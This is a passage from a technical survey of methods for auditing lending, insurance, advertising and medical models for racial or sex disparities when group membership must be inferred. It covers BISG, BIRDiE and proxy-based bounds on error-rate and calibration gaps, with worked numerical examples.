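In one example, the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. In the other, it favours group b within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of group b and 70% of group a in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30% of group b and 20% of group a in the low-income one. The table shows the regression estimate and the weighted estimate from their formula alongside their figures for the true and thresholded gaps.

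| | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision depends only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Lender favours group b in each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 | 18 | 115 |

Thresholding is badly wrong in both cases because it counts the successful members of group b in the high-income neighbourhood as members of group a, and the unsuccessful members of group a in the low-income neighbourhood as members of group b. Weighting is exact when only the neighbourhood matters, but overstates the gap when the lender favours group b among neighbours. Regression assumes that neighbourhood does not affect approval. Here it has a strong effect, so regression gives impossible answers, such as a gap of 250 points, which an auditor would notice.

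Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011–2012 that included self-reported race, with census tract as the only proxy. Thresholding overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. This was mainly because the Black and Hispanic applicants kept by a high cut-off mostly lived in tracts where their own group predominated, and they had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63% and exaggerated the estimated gaps further.

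The error was smaller at 0.5 only because two large errors partly cancelled. They might not cancel in other data, so a low cut-off still isn't safe. An auditor without labels can't find the best cut-off, and a lender that wanted a particular answer could try several to get it.

Weighting underestimated the same gaps because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. It only slightly underestimated the gap between White applicants and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, while thresholding could overestimate or underestimate that gap.

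### Using surnames to separate race from place

McCartan and colleagues developed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which allows both race and place to affect the outcome. It assumes only that surnames make no difference once race and place are taken into account. Among White voters in the same area, for example, people called Smith should be as likely to register as Democrats as people called Thomas. Economists would call the surname an instrument for race.

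The method compares people with different surnames in the same place. Suppose that in one town, 80% of applicants with one surname belong to group a and the lender approves 66% of them, while 20% of those with another surname belong to group a and the lender approves 54%. If surname matters only through race, then

0.8 × (group a's rate) + 0.2 × (group b's rate) = 66%

0.2 × (group a's rate) + 0.8 × (group b's rate) = 54%

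The solution is 70% for group a and 50% for group b. Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. The auditor solves the equations for each place, then averages the results over places, giving more weight to places where more members of the group live.

Solving the equations directly can give rates below zero or above 100% in small samples. BIRDiE avoids this by alternating between two steps. It first uses the BISG probabilities to estimate each race's outcome rates, then uses each person's own outcome to update that person's race probabilities. For example, if Black voters in an area mostly register as Democrats, BIRDiE raises the probability that a registered Democrat there is Black. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It can also pool information between places, which helps where few members of a group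 live.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on the million North Carolina voters. These are the estimates of how much more likely Black voters were than White voters to register as Democrats:

| | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 |
| Weighting | 24.1 |
| Thresholding | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, two versions | 47.9 and 48.5 |

BIRDiE's error was about 80% smaller than weighting's, but it still understated the gap by more than 6 points. Using blocks instead of counties made little difference to any method, so more precise addresses would not have made weighting accurate. BIRDiE did better mainly for Black and White voters, who made up most of the sample. The methods did about equally well for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters.

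The surname assumption was not exactly true in these data. The researchers sorted surnames into nine groups by likely origin and found that people with names common in long-established American families leaned slightly more Republican than others of the same race in the same area. Adjusting for these groups changed the estimated registration rates by 1 point on average and 3.6 points at most. The assumption could fail by more in a lending audit. A loan officer might discriminate by surname, or lenders might treat Indian and Vietnamese applicants differently while BISG puts both in one Asian category.

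BIRDiE can also give results that nobody can check. McCartan and colleagues applied it to 17 million tax returns for 2019 and estimated that 10.6% of White filers deducted mortgage interest, compared with 6.5% of Black filers, 4.6% of Hispanic filers and about 12% of Asian filers. The North Carolina test makes these figures more credible, but it measured party registration, which is a very different outcome from a tax deduction.

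*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) tests estimation methods on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area. All three authors work at Stratyfy, a lending-software firm. The true approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for White applicants. The typical error in estimates of this ratio was 10.6 percentage points with weighting and standard BISG, and 2.2 points with regression and adjusted race probabilities.

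This improvement is weaker evidence about real audits than it seems. The mortgage records contain no surnames, so the researchers drew an artificial one for each applicant from the surnames common in that applicant's race. This guarantees that surnames affect approval only through race, which is the condition an auditor would most need to check. Part of the improvement also came from starting BISG with a better estimate of the applicants' racial makeup. Hispanic people make up 45% of the area's residents but only 17% of its mortgage applicants, and adjusting for applicants' incomes lowered the assumed Hispanic share of applicants to 26%.

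Fisher and colleagues also simulated a case where place affects approval directly. When living in one area changed the chance of approval by about 30 percentage points, regression did worse than either thresholding or weighting. An auditor can avoid this problem by inferring group membership from surnames alone, but that made the estimates noisier in the Los Angeles test.

### Inferred race in regression audits

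Regulators and companies often want to know whether a gap remains after accounting for legitimate factors such as a driver's age. They run a regression with those factors and a race label for each person, and read the coefficient for each race. Some auditors use the most likely race from BISG as the label. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that with these labels, each coefficient mixes the effects of several races.

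Researchers combined the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for each voter's ZIP code, age and sex. The inferred race matched the self-reported one for 81% of voters. Of the voters inferred to be Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% had reported being White. Of those inferred to be White, 11% had reported being Black.

Average premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. To isolate the effect of mislabelling, the researchers assigned each voter the average premium for their reported race, then regrouped the voters by inferred race. People labelled Black averaged $2.08 above the true White average, because the label included many White voters. People labelled White averaged $0.37 above it. The estimated gap was therefore $1.71, about a third smaller than the true gap.

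Mixing alone would always pull the minority gaps in these data towards zero. With the actual premiums, the results were different:

| Monthly premium compared with White voters | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The inferred labels exaggerated the gap for Black voters by 29% and understated the other two gaps. The likely reason is that people in a mostly Black ZIP code are more likely to be labelled Black, whatever their race, and also face that area's premiums. Xin and colleagues found that the labelling errors were larger in ZIP codes whose racial make-up was far from the state average, and that the errors were still related to premiums after accounting for racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment.

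Adding control variables did not remove the exaggeration. After adjusting for age and sex, the gap for Black voters was $2.55 with reported race and $3.26 with inferred race. Also adjusting for the economic conditions of the ZIP code reduced the gaps to $1.74 and $2.27, but using inferred race still exaggerated the gap by about the same proportion.

The choice of estimator also matters here. Because these premiums depend only on ZIP code, age and sex, weighting them by accurate race probabilities for each combination of the three would have given the correct overall gaps. Real premiums also depend on driving records and credit, so the same weighting would not be exact for them.

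### Groups and places without census tables

BISG needs a table of surnames by race. The US Census Bureau publishes one only for names that occur at least 100 times and only for broad racial categories, and most countries have nothing similar. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with short lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can generate.

The lists alone are a poor guide to membership. A list of Asian surnames will probably include Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The researchers therefore use the lists only to sort similar names into clusters. They then compare each cluster's share of names with each group's share of residents across different places. If a cluster's share rises steadily with a group's share, the cluster must be common in that group. As in BIRDiE, this gives a set of equations covering more places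 than there are unknowns, and the solution replaces the missing table. Another version works without knowing how many members of each group live in each place, but it relies more on the quality of the lists.

Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on voters in Florida and North Carolina, on the 1900 US census, which counted Chinese and Japanese people separately, and on Lebanese voters, whose records give their religious sect. It was about as accurate as BISG where both could be used, and combining it with BIRDiE gave nearly the same gaps. Auditors could use it to study groups that BISG cannot cover, although it still assumes that names and places are unrelated within each group.

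The same researchers explain why thresholding can shrink gaps as well as exaggerate them. If surname matters only through race, then within any one place

thresholded gap = true gap × (1 − share of labelled members who are not members − share of labelled non-members who are members)

If these shares are 10% and 20%, the thresholding estimate is only 70% of the true gap. When an auditor combines many places, however, differences between rich and poor neighbourhoods can inflate the estimate by more than the mislabelling shrinks it. This fits the mortgage data, where thresholding overstated the gaps. An auditor who knows only how accurate the labels are therefore can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

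### Auditing ad delivery from outside

Researchers who audit advertising platforms have even less information than a lender, because the platform reports only totals. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied audits that run two ads at the same time for the same audience. If one job ad reaches a larger share of Black users than the other, the difference must come from the platform's algorithm, since differences in who is online would affect both ads equally.

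Past audits took race from voter records, which only a few states publish. When race is inferred instead, errors shrink the measured difference between the ads' audiences. Suppose Black users make up 60% of one ad's recipients and 40% of the other's, and the inferred label is wrong for 20% of Black users and 20% of everyone else. The measured shares would be 56% and 44%, reducing the difference from 20 points to 12. The smaller difference may not be statistically significant in a standard test.

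Imana and colleagues estimated how often the labels are wrong in a real population and adjusted the test to account for those errors. In simulated ad campaigns, the adjusted test found differences that the ordinary one missed, particularly when the audience or the difference was small. They used simulations because testing the full range of conditions with real ads would cost too much, so the evidence doesn't show how well the correction works on a live platform. The correction also assumes that the labels have the same error rates among the ads' recipients as in the audience from which the platform chose them. That assumption could fail if, for example, the algorithm favours Black users in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where the labels are more often right.

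Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of the people who see housing, job and credit ads, and adjusts delivery to reduce racial differences. Imana and colleagues could not tell from Meta's published description whether the system accounts for errors in the estimates.

### Is an imperfect estimate better than none?

People usually defend proxies on practical grounds. Without them, nobody could have measured the racial gap in tax audits, and the IRS would have had less reason to reconsider what its audits target. An estimate can also be useful even if it gets the size of a gap wrong. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which estimates based on inferred race sometimes overstated and sometimes understated racial gaps, but could still show their direction.

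All three methods can put the wrong group ahead. In Chen and colleagues' two neighbourhoods, suppose the lender approved 90% of group b and 60% of group a where incomes are high, and 50% and 20% where they are low. Overall, it would approve 62% of group b and 48% of group a. Weighting would put group a ahead by 11 percentage points, thresholding by 28 and regression by 70. The approval rates behind these estimates all fall between 0% and 100%, so the auditor would see no sign of the error.

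Such cases require strong favouritism within neighbourhoods that runs in the opposite direction to the difference between neighbourhoods, and they may be rare. An auditor who knows how a lender makes decisions may have good reason to rule them out. The defence is therefore convincing when the estimate is used to decide where to look next, as when a regulator chooses which lenders to ask for more data. Xin and colleagues similarly treat proxy tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. The defence is much less convincing when the estimate is used to decide a penalty, or when a company uses a small estimated gap to show that its model is fair.

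Fisher and colleagues argue that missing a real disparity harms society and the lender more than a false alarm that leads to a closer look. If so, weighting is a strange default for bias monitoring, because it understated the racial gaps in the mortgage applications and the voter file. They also cite a study of small-business loans in which weighting gave an approval gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points when the researchers inferred race from photographs.

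## Bounding error-rate gaps with an imperfect group predictor

Weighting, thresholding and regression all depend on how a proxy's mistakes relate to the lender's decisions, which an auditor without group labels cannot see. But an auditor who knows how often the proxy is wrong can calculate the largest gap those mistakes could hide. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) does this for gaps in true and false positive rates. The proxy is a group predictor, a model that guesses each person's group from recorded features. The developer measures the predictor's error rates on a separate dataset that has group labels but no outcomes. The auditor then applies the predictor to the people whose decisions and outcomes are on file.

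### From error rates to a ceiling

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, and the predictor labels each one as a member of the group (a proxy member) or a non-member (a proxy non-member). Of the 5,000 applicants who would repay, half are proxy members and half are proxy non-members. The lender approves 2,000 of these 2,500 proxy members (80%) and 1,750 of the 2,500 proxy non-members (70%), so the measured gap in true positive rates is 10 percentage points.

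The predictor wrongly includes 100 non-members in the group and misses 100 members. Each kind of mistake affects 1% of all applicants. The auditor knows these totals but not who the 200 people are.

The true gap is largest if all 200 would repay, and the lender refused the people wrongly included and approved the missed members. Once everyone is placed in the right group, the approval rates are 84% for members (2,100 of 2,500) and 66% for non-members (1,650 of 2,500), a gap of 18 points. If the lender instead approved the people wrongly included and refused the missed members, the rates are 76% and 74%, a gap of 2 points. The true gap is therefore between 2 and 18 points, so the auditor knows that members have the higher rate.

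If each kind of mistake affects 3% of applicants, the gap lies between −14 and +34 points, so its direction is no longer certain.

In general, let n₁ be the fraction of the population who are proxy members with Y = 1, and t₁ their measured true positive rate. Let n₀ and t₀ be the same quantities for proxy non-members. Let w be the fraction of the population wrongly included in the group, and m the fraction who are missed members. The theorem then amounts to

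largest gap = (n₁t₁ + m) / (n₁ + m − w) − (n₀t₀ − m) / (n₀ − m + w)

smallest gap = (n₁t₁ − w) / (n₁ + m − w) − (n₀t₀ + w) / (n₀ − m + w)

The denominators are the sizes of the true groups if everyone the predictor mislabels has Y = 1. The ceiling is the larger of the two gaps in absolute value. Using people with Y = 0 instead gives the ceiling for false positive rates.

Each ceiling is tight because some population consistent with the data reaches it, although Bharti, Yi and Sulam consider such populations unlikely. No single population can reach both ceilings, because the one for true positive rates requires everyone whose group is mispredicted to have Y = 1, while the one for false positive rates requires them all to have Y = 0.

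### What the auditor can check

The formula works only if the mislabelled people in each proxy group could all have been approved or could all have been refused. Among proxy members who would repay, the numbers approved and refused must each be at least the number the predictor wrongly included. In the example, the lender approved 2,000 and refused 500, both well above the 100 wrongly included. Among proxy non-members who would repay, both numbers must be at least the number of members the predictor missed.

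The auditor can check this condition, unlike conditional independence, without group labels. But it excludes some very good models. If the lender had approved 2,450 of the 2,500 proxy members, the formula would give true members an approval rate of 102%. Bharti, Yi and Sulam expect a more complicated bound could cover such cases.

The theorem assumes that the lender's applicants and the dataset used to measure the predictor's error rates come from the same population. The auditor cannot use unlabelled records to check whether the error rates are the same in both. If the predictor makes each kind of mistake for 3% of applicants instead of the reported 1%, the auditor will state a maximum gap of 18 points when the true gap could be 34.

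The predictor also has to be very accurate. About 20% of McCartan and colleagues' race predictions for North Carolina voters were wrong. If the lender's predictor had the same error rate, wrongly including 10% of applicants and missing another 10%, there would be 1,000 wrongly included people but only 500 refusals among the proxy members who would repay, so the condition would fail.

Small groups need even more accurate predictors because the ceiling depends on the number of mistakes relative to the size of the group. Suppose only 200 proxy members would repay, compared with 4,800 proxy non-members, and the approval rates are still 80% and 70%. A predictor that wrongly includes 40 people and misses 40 is right for 99.2% of applicants, but the ceiling is 31 points.

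### Ceilings on real data

Bharti, Yi and Sulam tested the method on CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays. One model predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and another predicted the patient's sex from the image, with an error rate of 2.3%. The upper bound on the gap in true positive rates between the sexes was about 10 percentage points. For false positive rates, their reported figures imply an upper bound of roughly 30 points. Only about a sixth of the X-rays were normal, so the same number of errors in predicting sex could distort that comparison much more.

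The ceilings rise quickly as the group predictor becomes less accurate. In data on players in the FIFA 2020 video game, a model that guessed from names whether a player was French or Spanish was wrong for 5.3% of players. The reported rates imply a ceiling of about 25 points on the true positive gap for a model predicting high wages. In Californian census data, a sex predictor was wrong for 7% of people, and the same ceiling for a model predicting public health insurance works out at about 50 points. The insurance model's false positive rates were too low to meet the theorem's condition, so the theorem gave no ceiling on the false positive gap.

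### Lowering the ceiling

A developer can adjust a model to lower the ceiling on its error-rate gaps. Hardt and colleagues proposed a correction for equalized odds that randomly changes some decisions, with probabilities that depend on the original decision and the person's group. A linear program finds the probabilities that equalize the error rates with the least loss of accuracy. Bharti, Yi and Sulam use the predicted group instead and choose the probabilities that give the smallest ceiling.

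The distance between the largest and smallest possible gaps is

width = (m + w) · [1 / (n₁ + m − w) + 1 / (n₀ − m + w)]

The width of the range doesn't depend on the lender's decisions, so changing them can only shift the range. The ceiling is lowest when the range is centred on zero. In the first example, equalizing the approval rates of the two proxy groups moves the range from 2–18 points to −8 to +8. No model that meets the condition has a ceiling below 8 points, so a lower ceiling would require a better predictor.

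Equalizing the proxy groups gives the lowest ceiling when the two kinds of mistake are equally common. With lopsided mistakes, the safest model is usually unequal on the proxy. Suppose the predictor wrongly includes 200 non-members and misses nobody, and the lender approves 75% of creditworthy applicants in both proxy groups. The true gap could be anywhere from −4 to +12 points. Lowering the rate for proxy members to about 71% centres the range at −8 to +8. (If both rates are exactly 50%, the range is already centred and equality is safest.)

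On the X-rays, the correction lowered the upper bound on the true positive gap from about 10 percentage points to 6, with a small loss of accuracy. In a simulation where the group predictor made only one kind of mistake, simply equalizing error rates across the proxy groups gave a higher upper bound on the false positive gap than leaving the model unchanged.

But a lower upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap. In the lopsided example, suppose the lender approves the 200 wrongly included people at the same rate as other proxy members. Equalizing rates across the proxy groups then equalizes them across the true groups, while the "safest" model approves true members 3.4 points less often than others. Bharti, Yi and Sulam acknowledge that simple equalization can look better on the true gap, and reply that a developer without labels can't observe that gap. They are right about what a developer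 can prove, but accepting a likely gap of 3 points to reduce the worst case from 12 to 8 is a questionable trade, especially when the likely gap hurts the group the correction is meant to protect.

### Parity on the proxy can hide a gap

Many developers simply make their model fair to the predicted groups and hope that this makes it fair to the real ones. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, give a counterexample for demographic parity. In whole numbers, with a lender that approves high scores, it looks like this:

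| Feature value | Group members | Others | Predicted group | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 0 | Member | 400 |
| Middle | 0 | 600 | Non-member | 0 |
| High | 200 | 400 | Non-member | 600 |

The predictor makes the best possible guess from the feature and is wrong for only 10% of people. The lender approves exactly half of each predicted group, 400 of 800 and 600 of 1,200, but it approves 60% of the true members and 40% of everyone else. All 200 members whom the predictor misses have high feature values and get loans, while only half of the other 800 members get loans. No other arrangement of the predictor's mistakes could produce a larger gap.

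A second counterexample concerns models that use the group label to adjust their scores. With true labels, half of each group scores above 0.625. When the developer replaces the labels with predictions, 25% of one group and 50% of the other do. Generali Lince and colleagues prefer a method that uses each person's probability of group membership instead of a yes-or-no guess, and in their tests it usually gave a better trade-off between accuracy and parity.

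### When equality on the proxy carries over

Equality on the proxy does carry over if the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the decisions among people with the same group and outcome. Under this assumption, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, show that

measured gap in true positive rates = γ × true gap

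The factor γ is between 0 and 1, so the proxy understates the gap. If the measured gap is zero, the true gap is also zero, unless the proxy is no better than chance and γ = 0. When both groups have equally many people with Y = 1,

γ = |1 − a − b| / (1 − (a − b)²)

where a is the fraction of these members that the proxy misses, and b is the fraction of these non-members that it wrongly includes. If both are 20%, then γ = 0.6 and a true gap of 10 points looks like 6. If the proxy misses 40% of members but wrongly includes nobody, γ is 0.71 and the same gap looks like 7.1 points.

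The total number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but lopsided mistakes give a better estimate. As in Chasalow and colleagues' formula for thresholding, the estimated gap shrinks by the combined share of wrong labels in the two proxy groups, which is 40% (20% + 20%) in the first case and 29% (0% + 29%) in the second. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of mistakes and equal base rates, the most lopsided split distorts the estimate least.

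Overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a proxy. On the Adult census data, the true gap between the sexes for one income model was 11.5 points. A sex predictor with 83.8% accuracy gave an estimate of 20.5 points, while one with 82.7% accuracy gave 12.0.

An auditor cannot test the independence assumption without records that combine group labels, outcomes and decisions, but it is sometimes plausible. In the FIFA data, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues guessed from names whether players were English or German, and studied a model that predicted wages from age and skill rating. Among players with the same nationality and wage level, names should have little to do with age or skill. Dividing the measured gap by γ, which the researchers estimated from 250 labelled players, reduced the average error from 8.3 points to 4.6. On Adult, where the assumption clearly failed, the corrected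 estimates were worse than the uncorrected ones.

*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies the correction of Hardt and colleagues when a developer calculates it from noisy group labels but applies it using true ones. An employer might do this if it trained a model on guessed genders and could ask new applicants for theirs. The correction cannot increase the gap in either error rate if two conditions hold. First, the noisy label must be independent of the original prediction, given the true group and the outcome. Second, for each outcome, the label's error rates in the two groups must add up to at most 100%, with neither equal to 100%. The second condition holds if the noise flips labels at random less than half the time and the two groups are of equal size.

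The researchers tested this on a survey of drug use with 1,885 respondents, using two personality traits to guess each person's gender, and the guesses were wrong 40% of the time. For predictions of amphetamine use, the correction still reduced the true positive gap from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the false positive gap from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the false positive gap rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points, an increase they attribute to the small sample.

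Either condition can fail without the developer knowing, and the correction may then increase the gap. When the researchers corrupted labels on the Adult data only for people whose outcomes the model had mispredicted, even moderate noise made the corrected model much less fair. The result also offers little help to a lender that never learns anyone's group, because applying the correction requires true labels.

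### Training for every plausible grouping

A developer can train a model to be fair under every grouping that the noisy labels leave plausible, instead of assuming that the labelling mistakes are harmless. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) propose two such methods in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* and prove that they satisfy the fairness criterion on the true groups. Hashimoto and colleagues' robust training covered every group above a certain size. With noisy labels, training can cover fewer groups, because the true group must be fairly close to the labelled one.

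In two case studies, the robust methods gave better guarantees for the true groups than training on the noisy labels alone. But these guarantees require a limit on how far the noisy groups can be from the true ones, and the developer cannot get that limit from unlabelled records. If the developer sets it too low, the guarantee may be false. A very high limit requires the model to be fair to almost any group, which leaves few useful models.

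### Proxies built for the models that will use them

The proxy can also be designed so that fairness measured with it carries over to the true groups. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) describes an organization that has people's features and group labels but does not know which models others will later build. The organization publishes a proxy that gives each person a number, which the developers of those models use in place of the missing group label.

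For demographic parity, the proxy must be right on average among the people approved by each model in a stated class. In the counterexample above, the yes-or-no proxy fails because it classifies none of the 600 people with high feature values as members, although 200 of them are. A proxy that assigned each of those 600 people a value of one third would give the correct count of 400 + 200 = 600 approved members, and the lender would then see the 20-point gap.

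The organization doesn't need outcomes to check this property on its own labelled data, because demographic parity doesn't involve them. A lender without labels can check that its model belongs to the stated class, but not that the proxy remains accurate for its own applicants. Error rates are harder because the proxy must be right on average among the people whose outcomes a model gets wrong, and that set depends on the model's predictions. A proxy meant for many prediction tasks must therefore be accurate on the errors each model would make in each task.

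### Three weak proxies instead of one strong one

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that auditors should avoid accurate proxies because these expose people's private information. They show that three inaccurate proxies are enough to recover the true gap if the proxies' mistakes are independent.

The method infers each proxy's error rates from how often the proxies agree. Three yes-or-no proxies can give eight patterns of answers. If the proxies err independently within each group, the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent equations in seven unknowns, which are the group's share and two error rates for each proxy. Solving the equations separately for approved and refused applicants gives the group's share of each, and therefore its approval rate. Each proxy must be better than a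 random guess, but its mistakes are allowed to be related to the lender's decisions.

The researchers tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, using three programs that guess race from names. The programs were right for 69% of people on average. Using their guesses directly gave estimates of the demographic parity gap that were off by 41–51% of its true size, depending on the model. The most stable version of the new method, which assumes the same error rates for every prediction, reduced this error to 11–31%. The version that estimates those rates separately was often little better than using the guesses directly.

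The remaining errors are expected because three programs that read the same name will often make the same mistake. In the extreme case, three copies of one program would always agree, and the method would estimate their error rate as zero. The results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, were better when the proxies were very weak. When the proxies were 58% accurate, using them directly was off by 78%, and the new method was off by 9–20%. But the researchers simulated the extra proxies to make their mistakes independent, so this test is little evidence of how the method would perform with proxies that an auditor could find.

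Zhu and colleagues suggest using chi-squared tests on the proxies' predictions as a rough check of independence. Without group labels, these tests cannot show whether the method's assumption holds, because the method requires independence only within each true group, and proxies for the same attribute should be correlated across the whole population. If the three proxies can have different error rates, the model can fit almost any pattern of agreement, so the fit cannot test the assumption. A fourth proxy would provide 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, and some shared mistakes would show up as a poor fit.

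The privacy benefit is also smaller than the accuracy of a single proxy implies. If three independent proxies are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time. An auditor who adds more proxies to test the method can guess each person's group even more accurately.

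## Bounding calibration error with proxy groups

An auditor who knows how often a group predictor is wrong can also bound how far a model's predictions are off for the real group. Bharti and colleagues derived such bounds for multiaccuracy and multicalibration. These bounds need fewer assumptions than the equalized-odds ceilings on error-rate gaps. But they are weighted by the group's share of the population, and for small groups they often guarantee nothing.

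### Who holds which data

An auditor with a model f and records of people's features X and outcomes Y can calculate the model's mean squared error (MSE). But the auditor cannot use these records alone to certify the model for a group that depends on unrecorded attributes Z.

A second party, the proxy developer, has records of X and Z but no outcomes. For each group g in the collection G, the developer trains a proxy ĝ that guesses from X alone whether a person belongs to g. The developer then counts how often the guess is wrong:

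err(ĝ) = P(ĝ(X) ≠ g(X, Z))

The auditor receives the proxies and their error rates, but no individual records. For example, the auditor might be a hospital and the developer a research group that has asked other patients about their race. The hospital can run each proxy on its own patients and measure the model's error on the resulting proxy group.

The proxy's total error rate is enough to bound calibration error, however its mistakes relate to the outcomes. The equalized-odds ceilings also required the auditor to know how those mistakes divided between missed members and wrongly included non-members, and they required the lender's decisions to meet a condition.

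### From the proxy group to the real group

The share-weighted error on the real group splits into two parts:

E[g · (f − Y)] = E[ĝ · (f − Y)] + E[(g − ĝ) · (f − Y)]

The auditor can measure the first part, the error on the proxy group. Only people the proxy misclassifies contribute to the second part, because g − ĝ is 1 for a missed member, −1 for a wrongly included non-member and 0 for everyone else.

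There are two limits on how much they can contribute. No prediction is off by more than 1, so their contribution is at most their share of the population, err(ĝ). The other limit comes from the MSE. Even if these people accounted for all of the model's squared error, their own mean squared error would be MSE / err(ĝ), and their average error at most the square root of that. Multiplying by their share gives √(MSE · err(ĝ)). The auditor can use whichever limit is smaller:

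error on g ≤ error on ĝ + min( err(ĝ), √(MSE · err(ĝ)) )

Both errors are weighted by group share. The same bound holds for calibration error, because the argument applies to each score separately and the auditor can then average over the scores. The highest of the bounds for the groups in G is a certificate for the whole collection.

The first limit is smaller when err(ĝ) is below the MSE. This is usually the case, since a proxy might be wrong for 3% of people while a model of an uncertain outcome has an MSE of 0.15. The second limit matters for very accurate models. For example, the earlier hospital model, with calibrated scores of 0.05 for half of the patients and 0.95 for the rest, has an MSE of 0.0475. If the proxy is wrong for 10% of patients, the first limit is 0.10 and the second is 0.069.

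As in the case without proxies, the auditor can get a tighter bound by looking at the individual errors. In this example, 500 patients have an error of 0.95 and everyone else has an error of 0.05, so the 1,000 patients whom the proxy misclassifies contribute at most 0.05.

The same split also gives a lower limit, which Bharti and colleagues do not use. The error on the real group is at least the error on the proxy group minus the same allowance for the proxy's mistakes. A model that does very badly on an accurate proxy group must therefore also do badly on the real group.

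### Correcting averages by regression

If the certificate is too high, the auditor can adjust the model to reduce the MSE and the error on the proxy groups. The proxy's error rate will stay the same, because the auditor has no records of Z to improve the proxy with.

The correction for multiaccuracy adds a fixed amount to the prediction of everyone in a given proxy group:

new f(X) = f(X) + λ₁ · ĝ₁(X) + λ₂ · ĝ₂(X) + …

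Linear regression finds the amounts λ that minimize the MSE. At the minimum, the derivative of the MSE with respect to each λ is zero. That derivative is twice the signed share-weighted error on the corresponding proxy group, so the new model is exactly unbiased on every proxy group. The MSE can't rise, because setting every λ to zero would give the original model.

The regression has to fit the amounts together because groups overlap. Suppose two proxy groups of 200 people have 100 people in common. Predictions are 10 points too low on average in the first group and right on average in the second. Adding 10 points for everyone in the first group would make the second group's predictions 5 points too high on average. The regression instead adds 13.3 points for belonging to the first group and subtracts 6.7 for belonging to the second, so the average change is 10 points in the first group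 and zero in the second.

Some adjusted predictions may fall below 0 or above 1. Moving them to the nearest limit cannot increase the MSE, but it can bring back a little bias, so the auditor should then measure the errors again.

### Correcting calibration cell by cell

Calibration needs a correction that can treat each score differently. Bharti and colleagues use an iterative procedure with a tolerance α:

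1. Restrict the scores to an evenly spaced grid, and sort people into cells by score and proxy group.
2. In each cell, find the difference between the average outcome and the score. Square it and multiply by the cell's share of the population.
3. Add up these values for each proxy group. If every total is at most α, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the cell with the largest value and change its score to the cell's average outcome, rounded to the grid. Then sort people again and repeat.

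For example, suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are in one proxy group and have a score of 0.8, but only 50 of them return. The procedure changes their score to 0.5. Their mean squared error falls by 0.3², or 0.09. They are 1% of patients, so the mean squared error over all patients falls by 0.0009.

Patching a cell in one proxy group can disturb the calibration of another group that overlaps with it, so the procedure may have to adjust the same people's predictions more than once. It must still end, because the patches keep lowering the MSE, which cannot go below zero. The procedure stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds, with a calibration error of at most √α on every proxy group. To guarantee an error of 0.1, α must be 0.01, so the limit is 40,000 rounds.

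*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the original version of this procedure only lowers the squared loss, although it makes the model more complex. The version with a grid has a slightly weaker guarantee, because rounding can raise the MSE by a little more than α if the procedure stops early. The auditor can easily check this by calculating the MSE before and after.

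Bharti and colleagues prove that a correction cannot raise the upper bound on multicalibration error if the MSE does not rise and the new model's largest error on any proxy group is below the old model's smallest. The second condition is much stricter than necessary, because it is enough that the error does not rise on any proxy group. An auditor can also always recalculate the bound after a correction.

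As with error-rate gaps, a lower ceiling does not guarantee a smaller error on the real group. Suppose 1,000 people in a proxy group have a score of 0.3. Half of them belong to the real group, and 30% of that half return to hospital. Of the other half, 50% return. The correction raises everyone's score to the average, 0.4. This lowers the ceiling, but the predictions for the real members, which were correct at 0.3, are now 10 percentage points too high.

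### Tests on census records and chest X-rays

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on three prediction tasks. All the data include race and sex, so the researchers could hide these attributes from the model and later check the true errors, which were below the ceilings.

Two of the tasks use 2018 census survey data on about 200,000 Californians. The first is to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000, with race hidden. The second is to predict whether someone on a low income has public health insurance, with sex hidden. The researchers used 60% of the records to train the model and the proxies, 30% to correct the model, and 10% to evaluate it, and averaged the results over five splits.

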